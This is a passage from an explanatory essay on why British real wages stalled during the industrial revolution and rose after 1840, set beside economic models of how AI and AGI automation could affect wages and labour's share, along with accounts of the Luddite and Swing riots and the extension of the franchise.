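Allen also objects to Clark's output figures. Clark thought earlier historians had missed a lot of property income in 1801, partly because his rent records implied a larger tax base than the tax returns did. But those records covered new lettings. When prices are rising, as they were during the Napoleonic Wars, a newly let house rents for more than the average house, because most tenants still pay older rents. An estimate based on new lettings would overstate the country's income in 1801 and understate its later growth.

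Allen is defending his own series, but Crafts, who disagrees with him about labour's share, also sees no good reason to prefer Clark's wage data. It seems safer to treat Clark's figure as an upper limit.

### Three times as many people

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson argue in *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021) that rapid population growth caused the pause by holding wages down. The more common explanation is that owners of capital took most of the gains. England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860.

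The simplest version of their model has only land and labour:

W = (1 − α) × A × (Z/L)^α

W is the real wage, A is productivity, Z is the fixed amount of land, and L is the number of workers. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly adding workers lowers the wage. If α is 0.5, doubling the number of workers cuts the wage by 29 per cent, and productivity has to rise by 41 per cent to restore it.

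The Black Death of 1348 makes it possible to estimate α, which measures how strongly population growth lowers wages. The plague killed a large part of the population for reasons unrelated to wages, so the rise in wages afterwards shows how much crowding had lowered them. In the paper's full model, which adds capital, α is 0.54 before the industrial revolution and falls to 0.29 by 1860. The paper attributes the fall to coal, which supplied energy that had previously taken a lot of land to produce.

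Crafts does a similar calculation for 1770 to 1820, when the population grew by 1.13 per cent a year. Earlier studies suggest that the pre-industrial economy could have absorbed only about 0.5 per cent a year without wages falling. By 1820 Britain had about 35 per cent more people than that rate would have produced. In earlier centuries this would have cut real wages by about a quarter, but they rose by 12 per cent between 1770 and 1820.

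Allen partly agrees that population growth held wages down. When he removed it from his model of the economy, the gap between wages and output almost disappeared. But the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages rose strongly. Bouscasse and colleagues think wages could rise then because land mattered less, while Allen thinks it was because investment had caught up with the new technology.

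Their model explains wages better than it explains how income was divided. If we read its numbers as shares of income, labour received 23 per cent before the industrial revolution and 36 per cent in 1860, far below any of the estimates Crafts compares. They note that α can be larger than landowners' actual share of income if land and labour are poor substitutes for each other. So the model can't rule out a shift from wages to profits as well.

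Even if population growth caused the pause, it may be relevant to rich countries today, where populations are growing slowly or shrinking. In Allen's model, technology that multiplies what each worker can do affects wages in the same way as more workers, because both leave less capital for each unit of labour. AI systems that firms can copy cheaply and use in place of staff would be even more like a population boom.

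### Working longer for it

Nobody recorded how many days people worked, which is a problem for all the wage series. Historians usually know what a labourer earned in a day, and have often multiplied that by 250 days to estimate his yearly income. Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, avoided this by collecting records of 6,800 payments to unskilled men hired by the year. Many of these men also received food and lodging, so Humphries and Weisdorf added the cost of a standard set of goods to their cash pay.

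They then assumed that a day labourer worked enough days to earn as much as a man on a yearly contract. If a farm servant's pay and board came to £15 a year, or 300 shillings, a labourer on a shilling a day would have to work 300 days to match him. By this method, the working year grew from under 150 days in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the industrial revolution. The historian Hans-Joachim Voth, working independently from court records, estimated up to 330 days for the later period.

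Working 330 days a year instead of 250 raises annual earnings by about a third without any rise in daily pay. Humphries and Weisdorf find that yearly incomes grew much more in line with output per head than day wages did, and Crafts puts the rise in their series at 35 per cent between 1780 and 1840. Humphries and Weisdorf conclude that inequality between workers and capitalists was smaller than historians had thought, but that workers probably had to work more days a year to get their gains. Allen acknowledges that he did not adjust for the longer working year, so part of the productivity growth in his figures may be people working more.

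The longer working year makes the distribution of income look fairer but workers' lives look worse. How much worse depends on why people worked longer. If they gave up holidays to buy the new consumer goods, they presumably thought the extra work worthwhile. If they had more children to feed or had lost other ways of making a living, they were working more just to maintain their standard of living. Humphries and Weisdorf call the reason for the longer year the key unanswered question. They also find that the working year had been getting longer since about 1600, so factories can't be the whole cause.

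The estimate assumes that men could move freely between daily and yearly work. When Humphries and Weisdorf allowed for somewhat higher pay for day labourers, their results barely changed. Bouscasse and colleagues still describe the question as controversial, because an earlier study that used the same method on less data found only modest changes. There is little doubt that people in 1800 worked long years, but how much longer they worked than their great-grandparents is less clear.

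These are also men's incomes. According to Humphries and Weisdorf, an unskilled man could not support a wife and three children at a respectable standard on his own pay until the nineteenth century. Before then, wives and children had to earn something too, from hand spinning or, later, in the mills. A study of men's wages leaves out children's earnings and the schooling they lost, so it can miss gains or losses in a family's welfare.

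### Heights and deaths

The evidence on health is gloomier than the evidence on pay, but harder to interpret. An article in UnHerd, a British opinion magazine, reports that diets got worse during industrialization and that average height fell to one of its lowest levels ever. Height depends on food and illness in childhood, so it can be used to check wage estimates without a price index. If families had been eating much better, their children should have grown taller.

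Height is an imperfect check on wages, because a child who eats well but is often ill may also end up short. If towns made children sick, Clark's higher wage estimates could be right even though people were shorter. UnHerd reports that poor boys in 1790 were more than five inches shorter than rich boys. Few people worked in factories then, so most of that gap must have had older causes.

The same article puts life expectancy at birth in 1841 at 41.7 years and reports that both life expectancy and infant mortality had worsened. Infant deaths pull this average down, so many adults lived well past 42. If a fifth of babies died at birth and everyone else lived to 52, the average would still be about 42. Wage series leave out small children, who suffered much of the harm.

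Health was worst in the cities. Allen argues that Britain could not save enough both to equip its new industries and to house its growing population properly, so it built its cities cheaply. People moved there anyway, partly for the pay. Humphries and Weisdorf cite an estimate by Clark that building workers in towns earned up to 25 per cent more than farm workers, but that higher living costs, especially rent, offset most of the difference.

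A cost-of-living index includes the rent on a damp room next to an open drain, but not the tenants' risk of catching cholera. A family that moved from a village to Manchester could have earned a slightly higher real wage and lost more of its children to disease. A full account of living standards would have to subtract something for worse health and a longer working year from even the most optimistic wage series. Parliament eventually passed laws on sanitation and on children's hours in factories, but much of this legislation came late in the pause in wage growth or after it.

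### Other countries

It is hard to say whether other countries had a pause like Britain's. Humphries and Weisdorf note that wages and output per head also diverged over the long run in France, Germany, Holland, Italy and Spain. But Italy and Spain had few factories before the middle of the nineteenth century. If the gap opened there without them, machines can't have been the cause, and a longer working year becomes a more plausible explanation for Britain too. That still wouldn't show how French or German workers fared once their own factories arrived.

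A theory published by the economist Arthur Lewis in 1954 gives a reason to expect pauses in wage growth elsewhere. In poor countries where farms have more workers than they need, new factories can hire the surplus workers at a bare living wage. Profits grow while wages stay flat, and wages start to rise only when the factories have hired all the surplus workers. Allen thinks the theory fits Britain badly. Only 36 per cent of British workers were in agriculture in 1801, compared with 75 to 80 per cent in the countries Lewis had in mind, and British wages, though stagnant, were high by international standards.

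A country could therefore go through a Lewis pause for very different reasons than Britain did. Later industrializers also started with better machines, which might have shortened the pause by raising output faster or worsened it by ruining hand trades more quickly. Britain's pause lasted sixty years, but a single case can't establish a normal length.

### A career during a pause

A person who starts work in 2026 at age 22 and retires at 67 will work until 2071. The table shows how much more her pay would buy by then if average real wages grew as they did in Britain.

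| If real wages grow as fast as in | Rise over her career |
|---|---|
| 1780–1840, on Allen's headline figure | 9% |
| 1780–1840, on Crafts's newer data | 15% |
| 1780–1840, on Humphries and Weisdorf's yearly incomes | 25% |
| 1780–1840, on Clark's later series | 33% |
| 1840–1900, on Allen's headline figure | 82% |

On most estimates, a worker would see little improvement during her career, and the gains would go mainly to people who started work after her. If she did get the 25 per cent wage rise, she might have to give up a good part of her holidays in exchange.

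A young person in 1800 might do much better or worse than the average, and would have had trouble predicting which. As threshing machines spread, many farm labourers lost their winter earnings, and between 1830 and 1832 they rioted. Over roughly the same decades, Crafts reports, lower-middle-class families grew from 8.6 to 15.4 per cent of all families as industrialization created new kinds of work.

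How far the table applies to her depends on what caused the pause in wage growth. If Crafts is right that British wages grew slowly mainly because productivity did, then AI that raised productivity quickly would not produce the same kind of pause. If output per worker doubled during her career, labour's share of income would have to halve, say from 60 per cent to 30, for the average product wage to stand still. The lowest estimate of labour's share for Britain, in Allen's 2009 series, is 44 per cent in 1860.

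But she could still have trouble with prices, as the mill worker did. AI might make software, legal advice and design very cheap while rent and child care stayed expensive. Then, even if labour's share held steady and her pay kept up with output, her pay would buy hardly any more of the things she spends most of it on.

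## Why British wages rose after 1840

The average British real wage more than doubled between 1840 and 1900, after hardly rising for two generations. People who expect AI to bring a pause in wage growth and then large gains for workers assume that whatever ended the British pause would work again. Trade unions and new laws played some part, but economists mostly attribute the rise to investment, new kinds of work, cheaper goods, food prices and skills. Several of these raise wages only while employers need human workers.

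### Capital catches up with technology

Allen argues that Britain's new technology needed more capital than the country had, and that wages rose once it had built enough. His model, in the 2009 paper that named the pause, starts from what determines output:

Y = f(A × L, K, T)

Y is output, L is the number of workers, K is the stock of capital (such as machines, buildings and canals) and T is the area of farmed land. A measures how much each worker can do with the technology of the day. If A doubles, the economy behaves as though every worker had become two, so A × L is the amount of "effective labour". Capital grows through investment, I, and wears out at a rate d, which Allen puts at 2.4 per cent a year:

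K this year = K last year + I − d × K last year

Investment comes out of saving by capitalists and landlords:

I = (s_K × φ_K + s_T × φ_T) × Y

Here φ_K and φ_T are the shares of national income that go to profits and to rent on land, and s_K and s_T are the fractions of their income that capitalists and landlords save. The equation omits workers because household budgets of the period indicate that they saved nothing on average. Allen estimated that capitalists saved 19.6 per cent of their income and landlords 13.8 per cent.

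How much a country invests therefore depends on who gets its income. On Allen's figures, profits and rents were each about 20 per cent of income in the late eighteenth century, and his saving rates imply investment of 6.7 per cent of output. If profits rise to 42 per cent and rents fall to 8, the same rates imply investment of 9.3 per cent. Actual investment rose from about 6 per cent of output in 1760 to 11 per cent in the 1830s and 1840s.

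The other important number is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how easily employers can replace one with the other when their prices change. Allen estimates that it was about 0.2 in 1810. At that value, if wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of capital, employers increase capital per worker by only 2 per cent. Conversely, a 2 per cent fall in capital per unit of effective labour raises the return on capital by about 10 per cent relative to the pay for that labour. Substitution was hard partly because every new job in a growing town required housing and infrastructure as well as tools. Most trades also had only one practical way of doing the work. In the 1760s, weavers used similar looms in England, where wages were high, and in India, where they were low.

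After 1800, the effective labour each worker supplied (A) grew by 1.3 per cent a year instead of 0.4 per cent, and the workforce was growing quickly too. Effective labour therefore grew faster than capital, which raised the return on capital and the share of national income going to capitalists. Capitalists saved about a fifth of their income, and as that income rose, their savings made capital grow faster. By the middle of the century, capital was growing as fast as effective labour, so equipment and pay per unit of effective labour held steady. Wages rose because each worker supplied more of these units every year.

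Allen set the model's parameters using income shares from only two years, 1770 and 1860, yet it reproduces the timing of the change in between and tracks wages up to 1913. This is good evidence, but he chose the productivity term, A, to make the model's output match actual output, so it tests only how the model splits income between wages, profits and rents. Crafts disputes that split. With Crafts's shares for profits and rents, Allen's saving rates would have raised investment only from 6.4 to 7.3 per cent of output. The calculation is rough, because the saving rates come from Allen's income shares, but it suggests that much of the extra investment had another source. One source may have been railway building, which Allen thinks probably explains a jump in investment in the 1840s that the model misses.

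Capital per worker did grow faster after 1830, whatever paid for it. More capital raises wages when machines need people to run them, because a mill owner who buys more looms has to find more weavers. If machines ran themselves, owners could buy more of them without hiring anyone, so saving would still make the country richer but would no longer make workers scarce.

### New kinds of work

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats production as a list of tasks, some for people and some for machines. When machines take over a task from people, labour's share of the value produced always falls, which the paper calls the displacement effect. New tasks in which people are worth employing always raise both labour's share and the demand for labour, which it calls the reinstatement effect.

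The task framework explains what sets labour's share of output, and through it the wage. Suppose production takes 100 equally important tasks, and customers spend the same amount on each one however cheap it becomes. If people do 60 of the tasks, they earn 60 per cent of the income. Then:

real wage = labour's share of tasks × output per worker

| | Tasks people do | Output per worker | Real wage | Change from start |
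|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 100 | 60 | |
| Machines take over some tasks | 40% | 130 | 52 | −13% |
| New tasks appear for people | 50% | 130 | 65 | +8% |

With people doing only 40 per cent of the tasks, output per worker would have to rise by 50 per cent, not 30, to keep the wage at 60. Machines that are only slightly better than people are therefore the worst for workers, because they replace people without adding much output.

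Acemoglu and Johnson report that new tasks were not central to British industrialization before the railway age began in the 1830s, and were not widespread until after about 1850. This timing fits the rise in wages and Allen's figures, which show labour's share climbing from around half in the middle of the century to about 60 per cent in 1900. But Allen's model produces that recovery from capital accumulation alone, without new tasks. Railways fit either explanation, because they were an enormous investment and also created new occupations. The growth of A in Allen's model may also include some of the effect of new tasks, because he calculated it from the output growth that the other inputs didn't explain.

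The evidence for the framework is better for the recent United States. Acemoglu and Restrepo used industry data to explain why employment grew more slowly in the three decades before their paper. They found faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, a weaker reinstatement effect and slower productivity growth. They argue that past automation coincided with rapid wage growth because of other technological changes. If that's right, British wage growth after 1850 depended on a supply of new tasks that isn't guaranteed.

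The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, which Acemoglu and Johnson help direct, thinks AI could create new tasks for people, and expects workers to share in the gains more readily if firms use it that way than if they use it mainly to replace them. That is plausible for the next few years, but *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) gives a reason to doubt it in the longer run. Korinek and Suh divide work into pieces much smaller than job descriptions, roughly the basic functions of a brain. A new job such as writing prompts for a chatbot then looks much less new, because people were already deciding what they wanted, writing requests, judging the answers and deciding whether to try again before chatbots existed. If machines can do every such piece, and can combine them, they can do a new job as soon as someone invents it.

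### Cheaper goods and more customers

Automation can also increase employment in the same industry, if cheaper goods attract enough customers. The price elasticity of demand measures how strongly sales respond to price. Suppose a machine halves the price of cloth and the labour needed to make each yard. If the elasticity is 2, sales quadruple and employment doubles. If the elasticity is 0.5, sales rise by only 41 per cent and employment falls by 29 per cent.

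Acemoglu and Johnson describe a second way that machines can raise wages, by leaving customers with more money to spend. A family that pays less for shirts can spend the savings on furniture or a railway ticket, and those industries may hire more workers. Acemoglu and Johnson warn that neither guarantees higher wages, because the machines may displace more workers than the extra demand employs.

Customers bought much more British cotton when its price fell, so the industry kept adding jobs even as the handweavers disappeared. But so many people could do the work that mills could expand without paying more. Growing demand raised wages in general only when other employers also wanted those workers.

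Cheap goods might do the same for some occupations exposed to AI. If AI halves the cost of software, companies may order so much more of it that they need more people to specify and check it. This works only if each unit still needs some human work, as cloth still needed people to mind the looms. If it needs none, no jobs are created however much sales grow. Customers may spend their savings in other industries, but that doesn't help either if those industries can also expand by buying machines.

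### Food, emigration and population

After 1870, railways and steamships brought so much American grain to Europe that wheat became much cheaper. Millions of British people also moved to North America and Australasia, which left fewer workers competing for jobs at home. Allen agrees that both raised real wages but thinks neither was fundamental. He built his model for a fairly closed economy, with no grain imports or emigration, and it still matches wages after 1860, although its errors in income shares are larger than for earlier decades.

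Cheaper wheat may explain some of the recovery that Allen's model attributes to capital. Between 1860 and 1900, real wages rose about 26 per cent relative to output per worker. Because Allen measured wages by what they could buy, cheaper bread would have raised labour's share in his figures, just as expensive bread had lowered it earlier.

Cheap American grain can't have started the rise, though, because wages were already growing before 1860. Slower population growth can't explain it either, because population growth didn't slow. Emigration only kept the population from growing faster. Savings also went abroad, which would have held British wages down by leaving less capital at home.

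Of these causes, cheap imports probably have the closest parallel with AI. A nurse whose pay doesn't rise is still better off if AI makes her medicine and legal advice cheaper, whether or not employers need more nurses. But the benefit is limited to the things AI makes cheap. Emigration offers less hope, because British emigrants moved to places where labour was scarce, while AI systems can work anywhere with a data connection.

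### Schooling

Schooling does little to explain how the rise in British wages began. Allen left it out of his model because literacy and school attendance hardly increased during the industrial revolution, and Britain spent much less on education than on physical capital. Pay differences between occupations also stayed roughly constant. If employers had badly wanted more skilled workers, they would have raised skilled pay relative to unskilled pay.

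Education may have mattered more later in the century. The economists Oded Galor and Omer Moav have argued that early industrial economies mainly needed machines and buildings, and needed educated workers only afterwards. Allen's model, which follows wages to 1913, assumes that workers' education never changed, but schooling could still have contributed to the rise in wages. Better-educated workers would produce more, and Allen would have counted the extra output as a rise in A.

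Training is also the usual advice to workers who fear automation. Korinek and Suh extend their model to workers with different skills, where a worker's skill is the most complex task she can do. Once machines can do tasks of that complexity, they can replace her, and her training loses its value. The people who have invested most in training lose most. Those still ahead of the machines can earn more than ever, but they become a shrinking share of the workforce. In this model, schooling therefore helps a student only if it prepares her for tasks more complex than any that machines will be able to do during her career.

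### A machine that works for two dollars an hour

Suppose a machine can do an hour of a bookkeeper's work for 2 dollars, and anyone can buy more machines at that price. A firm paying a bookkeeper 20 dollars an hour would save 18 by switching, and the machine would still be cheaper if she offered to work for 3. If she asked for 1.50, firms would prefer her and bid her wage up to about 2. Competition therefore holds the wage for that work near 2 dollars.

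More capital doesn't change this. When British owners saved more, they built more mills and competed for the same workers. Here they use the extra savings to buy more machines at 2 dollars an hour, so no firm has a reason to pay a person more than that. If the machines' cost falls to 50 cents an hour, the wage falls to 50 cents too. It could fall below a person's upkeep cost, as the value of a horse's work once did.

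If an hour of machine time costs 2 dollars and that sets the hourly wage, an hour's work buys one loaf of bread at 2 dollars. If better technology cuts the price of bread to 20 cents while machine time still costs 2 dollars an hour, the same work buys ten loaves. So a wage set by the cost of a machine can rise in real terms, but only if the things workers buy get cheaper faster than machine time does.

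### Wages as automation approaches completion

Korinek and Suh turn this into a model of the whole economy. In their model, machines can do every task up to some level of complexity, and only people can do the rest. Economists often call AI that can do every task people can artificial general intelligence, or AGI. One unit of capital in the model can do as much of an automated task as one unit of labour. Tasks complement one another, so an economy with plenty of one task and little of another gets little use from the surplus.

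If Φ is the fraction of tasks that machines can do, labour stays scarce only while

K/L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

When machines can do half the tasks, an economy needs more than one unit of capital per worker to keep people scarce. At 80 per cent it needs more than four, and at 90 per cent more than nine. With less capital than that, some people do tasks that machines can also do, and their wage falls to what the same amount of capital would earn. The table applies the model's formulas to an economy with ten units of capital per worker, an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5 and a starting wage of 1.

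| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Automation is good for workers until machines do about 70 per cent of the work, because people concentrate on the tasks that are left. Beyond that point it is bad for them, because too many people crowd into too few tasks. A worker who extrapolated from the first three rows of the table would wrongly expect her wage to keep rising.

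The table holds capital fixed. When capital can grow, the outcome depends on whether saving keeps up with automation. Korinek and Suh consider a case in which machines automate a constant percentage of the remaining tasks each year and never quite finish. With their parameter values, wages grow in the long run at twice the rate of automation as long as that rate stays below 9 per cent a year, so automating 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year gives wage growth of 2 per cent. Above 9 per cent, saving can't keep up and wages grow more slowly. Above 18 per cent, wages collapse and stay down.

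These thresholds depend on the model's parameters. The model assumes that in a fully automated economy each unit of capital produces half its own value every year, which allows growth of 18 per cent. If capital were less productive, slower automation would be enough to make wages fall. The pattern of wages rising and then falling is more reliable than the exact numbers.

Korinek and Suh also simulated four scenarios, all starting with machines doing about 61 per cent of tasks and workers receiving 66 per cent of income.

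| Scenario | What machines can do | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of remaining tasks a year, without end | Grows about 2% a year | Rise roughly with output |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Eventually grows 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | Takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
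| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Grows as capital builds up | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

The 20-year and 5-year figures come from a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023 for when AGI might arrive. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), an overview of the scenarios, stresses that wages may fall if automation moves too fast, even if it is never complete.

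The bout of automation is the scenario most like Britain's. Technology advances faster than capital accumulates, and wages suffer until owners have invested enough to make labor scarce again. The recovery takes about nine years, compared with sixty in Britain, but the mechanism is much the same as the one Allen describes. In both AGI scenarios wages never recover, and Korinek and Suh prove that under full automation they collapse however much people save.

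British workers in Allen's model got richer without saving anything, because other people's capital required workers to operate it. Under full automation, workers would have to own some of the capital, or have a claim on what it produces, to share fully in the growth.

Extending the model to include an input in fixed supply, such as minerals, makes the outlook for wages worse, because capital can't keep growing fast enough to protect workers. With minerals taking 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario. Letting machines also do research improves the outlook, because better technology raises the returns to both capital and labour, so wages can start growing again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh expect both forces to operate but do not have a model that combines them.

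A government could also slow automation. In their simulation, a planner who wants the fastest wage growth starts holding automation back in year 14 of the baseline AGI scenario, and wages then keep rising. The lost output is small at first but eventually approaches everything the economy could have produced, so the country would probably be better off automating and compensating its workers, if they could rely on the compensation.

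### Whether human work keeps its value

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies what happens once computers can do every kind of work, given enough computing power, or "compute". He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, and suggests energy, food and science as examples. He calls other work, such as hospitality or crafts, supplementary. As compute grows, machines come to do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human.

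Wages then settle at or below the value of the compute that could replace the worker. An hour of work is worth what the compute it saves would produce elsewhere. Wages don't fall to zero, because compute always has other uses, but they stop rising with output. Restrepo uses estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that the world's computers might eventually perform 10^54. Even at 10^18 each, several billion brains would perform fewer than 10^28, so people would supply almost none of the economy's computing power and labour's share of income would approach zero.

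Wages can rise even as workers' share of income dwindles. In Restrepo's model, when machines also do science, technology improves everywhere, which raises the value of human work. For example, his equations allow compute to grow by 10 per cent a year, output by 15 per cent and wages by 5 per cent.

Restrepo argues that comparative advantage would let people gain from trade with AI but wouldn't make their wages high. Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties gain if each does the work in which its relative cost is lowest. Economists sometimes cite it to answer fears about AI, reasoning that people will always have something to specialize in. But the principle doesn't require both sides to specialize. When a large country trades with a tiny one, the large country can produce everything and set the prices, and the tiny one trades at those prices, as people would with AI.

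Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't end up worse off. Suppose some of them moved to a zone without AGI and worked as people used to. They would earn their old wages. If wages outside were lower, the economy could produce more by moving people into the zone, which can't happen in a competitive economy that already produces as much as possible. So total wages outside must be at least as high as the old ones. He assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. He concedes that the argument fails if the zone needs land or energy that the AGI economy could also use, though he thinks AGI would help expand the supply of both.

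Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, consider the benefit to workers "much less assured". They point out that Restrepo compares complete automation with no automation at all, whereas much work today is already automated. His guarantee that full automation leaves workers no worse off than no automation holds in his model, since the table above gives a wage of 1.0 in both cases. But if machines can already do 70 per cent of the tasks, full automation costs workers almost four-fifths of their pay.

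How abruptly wages change depends on whether compute or know-how limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually, workers move to other tasks, and total wages rise throughout Restrepo's transition, although some people's pay falls for a time. If compute is plentiful and only know-how is missing, firms automate a task as soon as someone works out how, and a worker who loses her last protected task takes an immediate pay cut. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture of the two and a long transition. They cite a study estimating that people would remain cheaper for decades at some tasks computer vision can already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

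Some work may stay human after machines can do it. Restrepo argues that much of today's work may never be automated, which is a weaker claim than the one Fortune (2026) attributed to his paper, that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. The work that remains wouldn't necessarily pay well. Firms leave it to people because people work for less than the machines would cost, so wages still can't rise above that cost. Korinek and Suh consider "nostalgic jobs", such as priest or judge, which a society might reserve for people. Enough of these jobs would keep labour scarce and wages rising, but society might not reserve them forever. For example, defendants might start asking for machine judges if those became clearly fairer than human ones.

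Thompson and colleagues make the best case that some human work will keep its value. People watch athletes partly because the athletes are human and have to struggle, so a faster robot would be no substitute. As people get richer, they also spend more of their income on entertainment, education and health care, where a human presence may matter. Restrepo expects that, with enough compute, AI could make up for the missing human touch in most cases. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI version of the best therapists in the world were available at any hour. Some people surely would, and the effect on wages depends on how much they would spend.

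The wage formula gives a rough estimate of how much customers must spend on human work to keep the average wage from falling. Suppose output per worker rises tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, and the only work left for people is work that customers insist a human must do. The average wage then rises from 60 to 100 if customers spend 10 per cent of their income on that work, but falls to 30 if they spend 3 per cent. It stays at 60 if they spend 6 per cent, a modest share for a rich society.

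However, the average does not show who would earn the money. Care and teaching could employ many people, but machines might do much of that work well enough for most customers. Sports such as football are safer from machines, but very few people play well enough for others to pay to watch.

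## Factory laws, trade unions and the vote in Britain

British pay began its long rise around 1840, mainly because employers needed more workers. By 1911 workers also had shorter hours, safer mills, free schools, legal unions and some insurance against sickness, and most men had a vote. Markets alone supplied few of these things, and workers and their allies got them through petitions, strikes, riots and acts of Parliament over more than a century.

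Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers share in the gains from new technology only if it makes an additional worker more valuable to employers and workers have enough power, through votes or collective bargaining, to claim part of the gain. The bakery described earlier shows why power might matter. Suppose a machine raises what one more worker adds from 6 loaves to 9. Owners who compete for staff would bid pay up to 9, but owners who agree not to hire each other's workers can go on paying 6. Early mill owners seem to have had an agreement like this. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, they refused to hire anyone who had quit another mill in the area, and the government never enforced the laws against combination when employers broke them.

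Power would not have helped workers much either without the right technology. A union of handloom weavers would have had little to bargain with once power looms could do their work.

In Acemoglu and Johnson's account, both conditions improved after about 1850. Railways and heavy industry created new kinds of work, while more men got the vote and unions gained legal rights. Because the two changes happened together, we can't tell from the overall rise in wages whether both were necessary. It is more useful to look at when workers made each gain and what happened just before it.

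### Soldiers against machine-breakers

The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 made it a crime for workers to band together to raise their pay or shorten their hours. Workers who could not legally bargain sometimes broke machines instead. The Luddite movement began in 1811 among the stocking-knitters of Nottinghamshire, who mostly attacked employers who had cut rates or made shoddy goods. The next year it spread to the croppers of Yorkshire and the weavers of Lancashire. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called such protest "collective bargaining by riot". Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men.

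Weavers also petitioned Parliament about their pay. Parliament did little, and by 1819 many weavers had concluded that they needed different members of Parliament. That August, perhaps 60,000 people gathered at St Peter's Field in Manchester to demand political reform. Cavalry charged the crowd, killing at least 15 people and injuring hundreds. Newspapers named the attack Peterloo, after the battle of Waterloo four years earlier. Parliament responded with new restrictions on public meetings and the press.

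Parliament repealed the Combination Acts in 1824, then passed a more restrictive law in 1825 after a wave of strikes. Unions were now legal and could bargain over pay and hours, but strikers who "molested" or "obstructed" anyone could go to prison. Forming a union remained risky. In 1834 a court sentenced six farm labourers from Tolpuddle in Dorset to transportation to Australia, officially for swearing a secret oath.

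Up to 1830, protest had won workers very little. The government could use soldiers against protesters, and most voters had property to protect.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The largest wave of unrest in English history started in Kent in August 1830. Farm labourers burned haystacks, smashed threshing machines and sent farmers threatening letters signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing". There were more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties.

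Threshing separates grain from its husks. Labourers had done it by hand with flails through the winter, when farms had little other work, and earned up to half of their winter income from it. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. The machines needed only horses, women and boys to run them, so they created no better jobs for the men they displaced.

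Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned them, added the machines listed in official farming surveys, and matched them with riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6 per cent of parishes with no known machine and 26.1 per cent of those with one.

Parishes with machines might have been unusual in other ways, so Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by soil type. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Clay therefore made machines less likely for reasons that should be unrelated to the labourers' anger. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and fewer riots in 1830, although they had been no calmer in earlier decades. By this method, each known machine led to more than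 six additional riots, while the simple comparison gave a figure of less than half a riot.

Six riots per machine is probably too high if we take it literally. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspaper advertisements had mentioned machines in only 36 of them, so each machine in the data stands for several that nobody advertised. The direction of the effect is still convincing, because it is hard to see how clay soil could have reduced rioting except through what farmers grew on it.

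Machines caused less unrest where people had other ways to make a living. In parishes near manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in parishes further away. The link was also weaker where landowners had enclosed less of the common land. Caprettini and Voth consider these comparisons only suggestive, but the pattern fits what happened to displaced spinners, who coped better in Lancashire than in the farming counties.

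The army put down the riots, and courts passed 252 death sentences, though the government spared most of the condemned. The riots may have slowed the spread of the machines. An earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that in areas where people had rioted, farmers adopted new technology more slowly for decades and patenting slowed. The published article does not repeat that claim, so it may not be reliable.

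Voth told the American Economic Association that the more jobs technology destroys, the more a society needs a welfare system that compensates the losers. England already had such a system in the Poor Laws, which paid relief to the destitute, but it was under growing strain by 1830. In 1834 Parliament cut relief back and forced many applicants into workhouses.

### Why the rich gave up their monopoly

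The rioters did not win the vote, but they may have helped other people win it. In November 1830, at the peak of the riots, the Whig leader Earl Grey became prime minister. He was an aristocrat who opposed universal suffrage, and he told Parliament in 1831, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow."

It is odd for rich people to share power with poorer people who will probably tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) explains it with a model in which the rich fear a revolution and nobody trusts their promises.

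Suppose a poor family lives on £10 a year and the rich pay no tax. If the poor could vote, they would tax the rich, and the family would have £14 a year. If the poor revolted, they would seize the property of the rich, but the fighting would destroy much of it, leaving the family with £13 a year. The poor can revolt only in years when they are organized enough to win, perhaps after a bad harvest or a lost war.

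In a dangerous year the rich can give the poor £4, but the poor know that the money will stop once the danger has passed. If one year in ten is dangerous and the poor value a pound next year at 90 pence today, the offer is worth about as much to them as a steady £10.76 a year. Revolt is worth £13 a year, so they revolt. To prevent this, the rich have to offer something that lasts, and the vote lasts because poor voters will set the taxes in every later year.

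If danger comes in nine years out of ten, the same offer is worth £13.64 a year. The poor accept the money, and the rich keep their monopoly on power. So a permanent threat can make democracy less likely. Acemoglu and Robinson think this is why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party in Europe, had Bismarck's social insurance long before real democracy. They have since posted a correction (Acemoglu and Robinson 2018), which is a reason to rely more on the paper's general logic than on its exact conditions.

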